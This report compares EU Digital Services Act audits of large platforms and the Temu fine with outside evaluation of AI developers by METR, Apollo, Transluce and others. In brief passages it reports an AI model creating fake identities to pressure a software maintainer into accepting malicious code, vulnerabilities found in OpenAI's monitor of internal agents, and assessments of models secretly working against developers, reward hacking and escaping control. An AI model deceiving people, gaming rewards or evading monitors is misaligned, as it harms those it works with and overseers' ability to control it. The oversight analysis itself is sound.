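An auditor can judge substance only if it has decided what the law requires. Holznagel expected the audit reports to explain, for instance, how often someone must post illegal content before it counts as "frequently" and the platform has to suspend the account. In its audit of Facebook, EY instead copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and sometimes added Meta's own definition. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation by EY, and its assurance report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. In X's second audit, BDO likewise made X responsible for interpreting the duties and developing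 benchmarks.

Meta defines "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. An auditor who accepts the definition can verify only that Facebook applies it correctly. Still, the audits made such benchmarks public, so outsiders can now dispute them.

Holznagel gives a more serious example from the duty to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will want to see. Campaign groups had complained that a user's choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram did not last. EY did not raise the problem. Holznagel thinks this was because EY had never worked out that the law requires an effective choice. A year later, KPMG's count contains no negative opinion on this duty for any platform.

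The auditors have a reasonable defence. Articles 34 and 35 are new and broad, and the DSA Observatory agrees that no settled benchmarks existed when the first audits began. If each audit firm wrote its own interpretation, two similar platforms could receive opposite opinions. Holznagel accepts that risk and compares it to lower courts disagreeing until a higher court settles the matter. His argument is better than the auditors' for duties that would otherwise have no outside standard, because an auditor who uses the company's definition only checks whether the company complies with its own reading of the law.

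Limited testing made it harder to notice such problems. For one of Facebook's duties, EY reported that it had inspected a report of illegal content and seen that Facebook automatically sent a confirmation. Holznagel could not tell from such descriptions whether the auditors had tried different devices, fictional users or different routes through the menus. The auditors apparently did not send large numbers of reports to see how the platforms responded, although an earlier German law on social networks had led to such tests.

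### No assurance on algorithms

Holznagel's last criticism concerns recommender systems. The law gives auditors access to the relevant data and requires them to have the technical skill to audit algorithms. Yet EY wrote in its audit of YouTube that it gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contain similar statements.

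EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that these are reasons to examine the algorithms. He also thinks that research, press coverage and whistleblowers' accounts already provide the reasonable doubts that oblige an auditor to run tests.

EY inspected documents and code for some of YouTube's algorithms and found that the main factors in the recommender system matched those YouTube had published. This suggests that YouTube's description is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the system leads a teenager from one video about dieting to dozens more, which a risk assessment should address. The DSA requires the auditor to judge whether the company has properly assessed what its system may do, not to guarantee that the system never goes wrong, which no auditor could sensibly do.

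Auditors can judge a platform's design when they choose to. In 2025, one platform, which KPMG does not name, received a negative opinion under the ban on manipulative interfaces because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

### Duties under investigation

The largest gaps in the audits are on duties that the Commission is investigating. In 2024, auditors gave no conclusion (a "disclaimer of opinion") on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY gave no conclusion on a total of 14 duties for Facebook, including those on protecting minors and on manipulative design. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold their conclusions in many such cases.

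The auditors say they lack evidence because the Commission may have documents that they haven't seen and that could change their conclusion. In its audit of X, BDO added that it knew too little about the reasons and benchmarks behind the investigation to design its own tests. The DSA Observatory suspects that auditors also fear for their reputation and legal position if they approve something the Commission later condemns. BDO limited its legal risk by accepting responsibility for its report only to X, as far as the law allows.

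Holznagel finds no legal basis for skipping these duties. The company can black out sensitive information in the public version of an opinion. A company's refusal to cooperate might excuse an auditor, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully.

The argument about missing evidence has some merit, since the Commission may have complaints, test results or internal documents that an auditor would want. But the auditor has a right to all relevant data from the company, so it could ask for whatever the company has sent to the Commission. It could then give an opinion on the evidence it had and state that the Commission might know more. FTI did much the same in its audit of X, which states that the audit does not prejudge any EU proceedings.

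The practice also removes the auditor's opinion for as long as an investigation lasts. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and the part about risk management was still open two years later. John Albert, writing for the DSA Observatory, notes that appeals could extend the gap by years.

### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting, which is not one of the large accounting firms, audited X between March and August 2024. It gave the only negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35 in that round, although the Commission was already investigating X under both articles.

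FTI found that X's risk assessment was late and lacked rigour. X had not properly examined how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected each risk. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. Under its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for listing this policy only as a safeguard, without also considering whether leaving the posts online created a risk.

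The other negative opinion concerned X's safeguards. X measured how much content it removed and how often it did so by mistake, but FTI Consulting could not establish that the company knew whether its policies reduced risk. FTI raised the need to measure this effect several times and reported that X's experts did not seem to consider such measurements relevant. Yet X relied on its safeguards when it lowered its residual risk ratings. FTI also faulted X for relying on users to state their own age when better methods were available.

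FTI's audit had its own weaknesses. FTI could not interview some of the staff it needed, and X redacted part of the evidence. FTI then treated the absence of proof that the safeguards worked as a failure, where another auditor might have given no conclusion. This is defensible because X must have effective safeguards and is the only party that can document their effect. But the negative opinion does not establish that the safeguards had no effect. FTI also often listed its sources of information in the space for audit criteria, so readers have to infer the standard it applied.

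FTI was probably too generous about X's public archive of advertisements. It gave a positive opinion with comments, despite finding the search function "overly challenging for the average user". The Commission later fined X partly over the archive. Its decision (European Commission, 2026) has a section on X's "claim regarding the conclusions of the independent audit", which suggests that X had used the audit in its defence.

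X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management. According to the DSA Observatory's summary, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) gave three reasons: the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The Commission might have disagreed on some points, but it is hard to see why it would have objected to X starting to measure whether its safeguards worked.

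For the next audit, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on ten duties because the Commission was investigating them. The ten included the duties to assess risks, consider the influence of the recommender systems and adopt suitable safeguards. Under the rule BDO quoted, the overall opinion should be negative only if the company fails at least one duty. BDO gave no negative opinion on any duty, but it gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten gaps. EY had similar gaps in its audits of Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion.

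According to BDO, fourteen other duties never arose during the period, so it examined only X's plans for meeting them. One was the duty to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content. It is surprising that a network of X's size had no such case in ten months, especially since FTI had discussed X's suspensions a year earlier and found it compliant with this duty. X may have suspended these people under its own rules and not counted them under the DSA, but BDO doesn't explain in its summary of conclusions why the duty never arose.

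BDO made no recommendations, and X (2025) wrote "Not applicable" under almost every heading of its reply. X stressed that the reason for the ten missing conclusions was beyond its control and that it had procedures in place for all ten duties. It also quoted BDO's remark that the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" if not for the missing conclusions.

The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and nothing published proves why X changed auditors. Albert argues that X could expect BDO to withhold its opinions because BDO belongs to the European Contact Group. Whatever its reason, X escaped a second examination of the faults FTI had found. When a client leaves after a critical report and hires a more cautious firm, auditors also have a commercial reason to be careful.

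### Two negative opinions on Pornhub

FTI also audits Pornhub. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

This opinion concerns substance, since FTI weighed the company's argument for leaving out a safeguard and disagreed with it. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 make such a judgement easier by stating that self-declared age is not enough and that sites with high-risk content need age verification. But an auditor does not have to wait for official guidance, as FTI had already taken a similar position on X's age checks in 2024.

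Pornhub's objections have some merit. Some visitors probably would move to sites with fewer safeguards, and a badly designed age check could expose very private information. But Pornhub would need figures to show that these harms outweigh the benefit to children, such as how many visitors moved elsewhere in places that already require age checks. FTI can repeat its opinion every year, but it can't make Pornhub introduce the checks, and the company can keep giving the same reasons until a regulator decides.

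## Who checks AI developers' claims

Large platforms must hire an auditor every year, and the law gives the auditor a right to the platform's data. AI developers mostly decide whether to let an outsider examine their work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators new access, on terms each company negotiated with its reviewers.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require an outside audit of a safety framework. SB 53 only requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how much those third parties contributed to assessing each new model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

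Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that has signed the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed. It may also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company chooses the evaluators and would normally pay them. It explains its choice to the AI Office and passes on any reports it can share.

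These evaluators examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Under the Code, the company itself reviews each year whether it followed its own framework.

OpenAI will soon need an auditor as well, because the DSA's audit duty applies to ChatGPT. The auditor will have a right to see, for example, how OpenAI assessed ChatGPT's effects on users' mental well-being. But nobody will have a similar right to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework when it released a model that could help with biological weapons.

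### METR's access to Anthropic

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got its current access. In one of them, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and agreed with it only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR revised its review to cover them.

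On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic chose METR and can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

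Anthropic said it let evaluators see information it would not publish because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's daily work better than its authority, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave.

METR's largest investigation of Anthropic began two months before this announcement, so most of it took place under narrower terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free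 of charge for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to test unreleased models itself.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

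One part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable analytical choices, such as a different assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so METR's overall estimate depends heavily on its other evidence.

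METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may fail.

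On the same day, METR published a shorter document on Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR had also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

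The public sentence was therefore true of that indicator, but it suggested a clear margin when there was almost none. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the problem.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced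 that it had met the threshold.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

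Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also called the details commercially sensitive.

The reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a much better way to train models, publishing it could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how many were necessary for safety. The subject of the investigation probably made the problem worse. Evidence about misbehaving agents may be embarrassing, but it is less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train models faster. When METR reviewed the risk of misaligned AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it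 reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text.

Regulators receive the full text of a platform's audit report, but no rule requires that they receive the full text of METR's assessment. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a tradeoff for getting the investigation but suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

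Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it could publish only the fact that the check had been planned.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside reviewers before it chose them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas of work and seven principles in September. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A short delay makes sense when a report would reveal a security hole, but a long one could keep customers from learning about a fault in a product they rely on.

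In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on the excerpts from OpenAI's plans in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and monitoring records; six people for four months |
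| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its own tools for analysing models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring of it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A few models, selected tests and many past transcripts; six weeks from early December |

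Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person on the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and how any refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

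Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce will be able to test at least one such model. If it found that the model deceived its users, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. Models used only by staff are often a company's newest and most capable, so the restriction covers the results that are hardest for outsiders to get any other way.

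Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it may also keep a worried engineer's account from ever reaching the public. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits on what it publishes "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

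These terms are weaker than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes many safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of that promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment for early 2027 but have not settled the details.

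Goodfire's role also differs from an independent reviewer's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make the models safer, but someone who helps debug a training run can't then give an independent opinion on how it turned out. This is why the DSA bars auditors from selling related services to the platforms they audit.

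In an earlier three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring, which could include a check of the repairs.

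### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test advanced models. Governments pay for this work, so a developer can't get a milder result by moving its business to another tester. But the institutes have depended on developers' cooperation for early access.

In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. The testers included METR, Apollo Research and both government institutes. OpenAI reported their findings in its system card "where possible and relevant", which left it to decide what was relevant. These tests mainly concern a model's abilities and behaviour, so a tester can find that a model is good at hacking without learning whether the developer followed its framework.

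Such tests can still reveal things a developer would not think to look for. During a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny attributes the account to Anthropic, so in this case the developer made the finding public.

### Comparison with the platforms' auditors

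The next table compares the DSA's audits with the two AI arrangements whose terms are best known.

| | Platform auditor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Legal duty | Anthropic's promise | Voluntary agreement |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The platform | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Payment | The platform pays a fee | None for the November assessment | None |
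| Access | All relevant data, by law | Broad, but Anthropic could refuse requests in the November assessment | A few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Main question | Does the platform meet each duty? | How large are the risks, and does Anthropic describe them correctly? | Do OpenAI's tests catch bad behaviour? |
| Limits on publication | Cuts in the public version, but not in the regulators' copy | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
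| Duty to answer recommendations | Within a month | No legal duty | No legal duty |

METR's work avoids several faults of the platform audits. Platform auditors often accepted the company's definition of a duty and checked whether the company had applied it. METR, by contrast, questioned Anthropic's survey, recalculated its figures and objected to the wording of its conclusion. Many platform auditors declined to give a conclusion when the evidence was incomplete, whereas METR gave an estimate with a wide range, listed reasons it might be too high or too low, and disclosed that its team was not unanimous.

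The lack of a fee also removes one source of pressure, since METR would not lose income if Anthropic replaced it, as X replaced its first auditor. But METR could lose the access its evaluations depend on, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future work with companies. A platform can also replace its auditor, but it must hire another, which has the same legal rights.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the November assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without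 that conflict reviewed this person's work. Accountants have to follow stricter rules. METR criticised two successive risk reports, which is good evidence that these ties have not made it an uncritical reviewer so far, but this doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke its authority.

That objection is most serious when a company refuses to cooperate. FTI Consulting could fail X for not showing that its safeguards worked, because X had a legal duty to have effective ones. If Anthropic or OpenAI withholds evidence, the evaluator can only tell readers that the evidence is missing, and a developer that never invites an evaluator avoids even that disclosure.

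### Proposals for compliance reviews

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents, according to the proposal as quoted by Gyges. METR's published work at Anthropic has so far dealt mostly with how large the risks are, so fully checking whether the company keeps its commitments would be additional work.

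Homewood, Williams and colleagues had worked out the idea in more detail in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its own framework. The company would have to decide who conducts the review, what information the reviewer may use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. For each decision, they describe a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so that a company could start small. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage a company's reputation.

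In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that such plans come too early. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, since training may only have made a model good at the available tests. She therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

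Her argument applies more to conclusions about risk than to promises about procedure. Without a mature science, a reviewer can still establish whether OpenAI ran the tests its framework requires, whether its Safety Advisory Group saw the results before release, and whether the promised safeguards were in place on the release date. But platform auditors mostly checked procedures like these, and companies could pass with a poor assessment of their risks. A compliance reviewer would also struggle to judge whether OpenAI had kept its unquantified promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. The reviewer could adopt OpenAI's interpretation, as EY did with Meta's definitions, or defend a stricter one and risk losing access.

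## What happened when regulators tested the claims

Besides reading a company's report and the auditor's opinion of it, the European Commission can demand internal documents, ask national authorities for their records, and buy products to see what arrives. It did all of this in its case against Temu, an online marketplace for cheap goods, many of them shipped from China. In May 2026 the case led to the first DSA fine for a poor risk assessment.

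### From Temu's first assessment to the fine

Consumer groups complained about Temu before it had written a risk assessment. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, filed a complaint with the Commission in 2024, and 17 national groups filed the same complaint in their own countries (BEUC, *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step*). In June 2024 the Commission sent Temu a formal request for information. Temu delivered its first risk assessment report at the end of September, and the Commission sent another request in October.

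The Commission opened formal proceedings against Temu on 31 October 2024, about a month after it received the report. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Temu under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists four subjects: the sale of illegal products, the possibly addictive design of the service, how Temu recommended products, and researchers' access to its data.

Temu could estimate in its assessment that buyers rarely encountered unsafe goods, but nobody could tell from the text whether that was true. To check for illegal products, an independent testing organisation working for the Commission bought goods on Temu as a mystery shopper and tested them.

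A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Commission officials said some had overheated and caught fire, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

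The Commission also obtained data from customs offices and from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check goods on sale. Their data showed high rates of non-compliance in the product categories they had tested. BEUC had published its own results in February 2025. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that BEUC found toys with up to 240 times the permitted amount of phthalates, chemicals that researchers have linked to reproductive harm.

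Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Customs officers probably open suspicious parcels more often than others, and BEUC was a party to the dispute. The Commission chose which categories to test, and its announcements contain no percentages or sample sizes. A high failure rate among chargers can't be extended to everything on Temu, because other kinds of products may be safe. But the Commission only needed to show that buyers would encounter illegal goods much more often than Temu had estimated, which didn't require a rate for the whole marketplace. Three groups of testers using different methods had all found many such goods.

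On 28 July 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Temu had not properly assessed the risk. These findings, announced in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025), already relied on the mystery shopping. Temu could then inspect the Commission's file and reply. The Commission issued its final decision on 28 May 2026, almost 19 months after opening proceedings, and fined Temu €200 million.

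### The three defects

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three faults in the 2024 assessment.

Temu had relied on general information about online shopping when it should have used the specific evidence available about its own service, including public reports and product tests. General statements about e-commerce would be equally accurate whether a marketplace inspected every toy or none.

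Temu had also seriously underestimated how often people in the EU were likely to come across illegal items. The test purchases mattered most for this fault because they let the Commission compare an estimate in the assessment with what shoppers found.

The last fault was that Temu had not properly assessed how its own design could spread illegal products, through its recommender systems and through its affiliate programme, which pays influencers a commission on the sales they bring in. A system that promotes popular bargains may show a cheap but dangerous charger to more people if it sells well, and an influencer on commission has little reason to test it first. Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had never before acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34.

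A careful reader could have found the first and third faults from the assessment alone, because both are omissions, but would have needed outside evidence to find the underestimate. Reviewers had criticised the social media companies for the same omissions.

One official told reporters that the Commission's case against Temu was about whether the company had the means to detect illegal goods and keep them from buyers, not about "100 or 200 illegal products". The Commission did not fine Temu for the unsafe chargers themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises".

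### Temu's objections

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the case concerned its first DSA assessment, from 2024, and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". It said it had cooperated with the Commission throughout and had since improved its risk assessment. In August, two companies behind Temu, PDD Holdings and Whaleco Technology, appealed (Tar and Crofts, 2026, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*).

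Temu is right about the date, but this is a weak defence. A fine punishes a past breach, even if the company improves after an investigation opens. The Commission also used an interim assessment from 2025 as evidence, so it had seen some of Temu's later work. But because of the date, the decision establishes little about how safe the marketplace was in May 2026.

The size of the fine is harder to call disproportionate. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* puts it at about 0.4% of the group's revenue. That implies revenue of roughly €50 billion and a legal maximum of about €3 billion, about fifteen times the actual fine. The better argument for leniency is that Temu was writing a new kind of document for the first time, with little guidance from the Commission.

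The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) objects more broadly that the DSA defines these duties vaguely. It also argues that they "rely on self-incrimination", because a platform must explain why its service is dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. A company can reasonably worry about this, because the Commission has used other platforms' assessments when opening cases against them.

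Temu's case supports the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about self-incrimination. The Commission fined Temu for understating the risks, and a franker report would have avoided at least part of the breach. Temu could also have bought and tested a few hundred products sold on its platform at small cost. The testers needed only a customer account, and Temu had better access than they did to its sellers and sales records.

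### The action plan and the second case

The DSA required Temu to submit a plan for correcting the breach by 28 August 2026. The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide. On 26 October the Commission accepted the plan. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports five measures. Temu will:

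- analyse the risks of its own platform specifically;
- use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal content;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommender systems help illegal goods spread;
- look at sellers who use Temu's features to promote listings that may be illegal.

These measures closely address the Commission's criticisms. Temu's promise of metrics goes further than most platforms' published assessments, but its value depends on what Temu counts. Repeated test purchases of randomly chosen products would reveal more than a total of removed listings.

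Temu must also write an interim risk assessment for the six months to 30 November 2026. News reports differ on whether the four-month deadline, which runs to late February 2027, applies to this assessment (The Brussels Times) or to carrying out the plan (EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*, 2026). If Temu doesn't comply with the May decision, the Commission can impose further payments that grow with the delay.

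Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu. The new case concerns the duty to adopt effective safeguards (Article 35), whereas the May decision concerned the duty to assess risks (Article 34). According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 17 November 2026, Temu's product checks and sanctions system are ineffective and its content moderation is weak.

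*Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the reasons at length. Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often doesn't check the reports it receives. It moderates listings mainly by checking the information in them, so a dangerous toy with a correct description could pass. When Temu closes a shop as a penalty, the trader can keep selling through other shops on the platform. The Commission had raised concerns about suspended traders returning when it opened proceedings two years earlier.

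The Commission found that Temu doesn't prioritize toys, electronics and cosmetics in its physical inspections, even though it classifies them as high-risk. It also found that Temu often failed to follow up its spot checks and didn't add inspections as the number of listings grew. A reader of Temu's assessment could see a sensible list of high-risk categories without learning that the list had no effect on which parcels its inspectors opened.

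Rijo notes that the Commission published no percentages, counts or reference periods to support these findings. Without dates, outsiders can't tell how far the findings apply to the improved systems that Temu described in May. Colliander (2026) reports in *Avstängda handlare säljer vidare på Temu* that Temu rejects the criticism. The company can now examine the file and respond, and the Commission may still change its view.

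### Preliminary findings on Meta and four pornography sites

The Commission has criticised other companies' assessments just as severely, but only in preliminary findings, and it can't fine a company until it makes a final decision.

On 29 April 2026 the Commission issued such findings on how Meta enforces its own rule that children under 13 may not use Facebook or Instagram. The European Commission (2026) calls Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". The assessment conflicts with evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use one or both services. The Commission also thinks Meta disregarded readily available research indicating that younger children are more vulnerable to harm from such services.

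Regulators did not need to make a test purchase here because other people had already gathered the evidence, which makes the omission harder to excuse. Surveys of children do have problems, since some children use a parent's account and some may not answer truthfully. But Meta could have disputed the figure with a better estimate, and an assessment was the natural place to do so.

The Commission also found that when someone reported an underage user, Meta often did not follow up properly and the child could keep using the service. Outsiders can check this by reporting test accounts and waiting to see what happens. Agence Europe reports that the Commission wants Meta to change how it assesses risk as well as its safeguards. Slaughter and May (2026) still described the findings on under-13s as preliminary in July, when the Commission added preliminary findings on Meta's addictive design.

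On 26 March 2026, a month before the April findings on Meta, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. It concluded that none of the four had assessed the risks to minors with objective and thorough methods. According to Engadget's *EU says Pornhub and others failed to stop minors accessing adult content*, the Commission thought the assessments put too much emphasis on business concerns, such as reputational damage. That is different from the risk the law requires platforms to assess, because a site could protect its reputation by keeping complaints out of the news while just as many children watched its videos.

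Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos also misrepresented or failed to take into account their consultations with organisations that specialise in children's rights and age checks. Claims about consultations are among the easier ones for a regulator to test, because it can ask the organisations what they said. If a company names the organisations, the public can ask them too.

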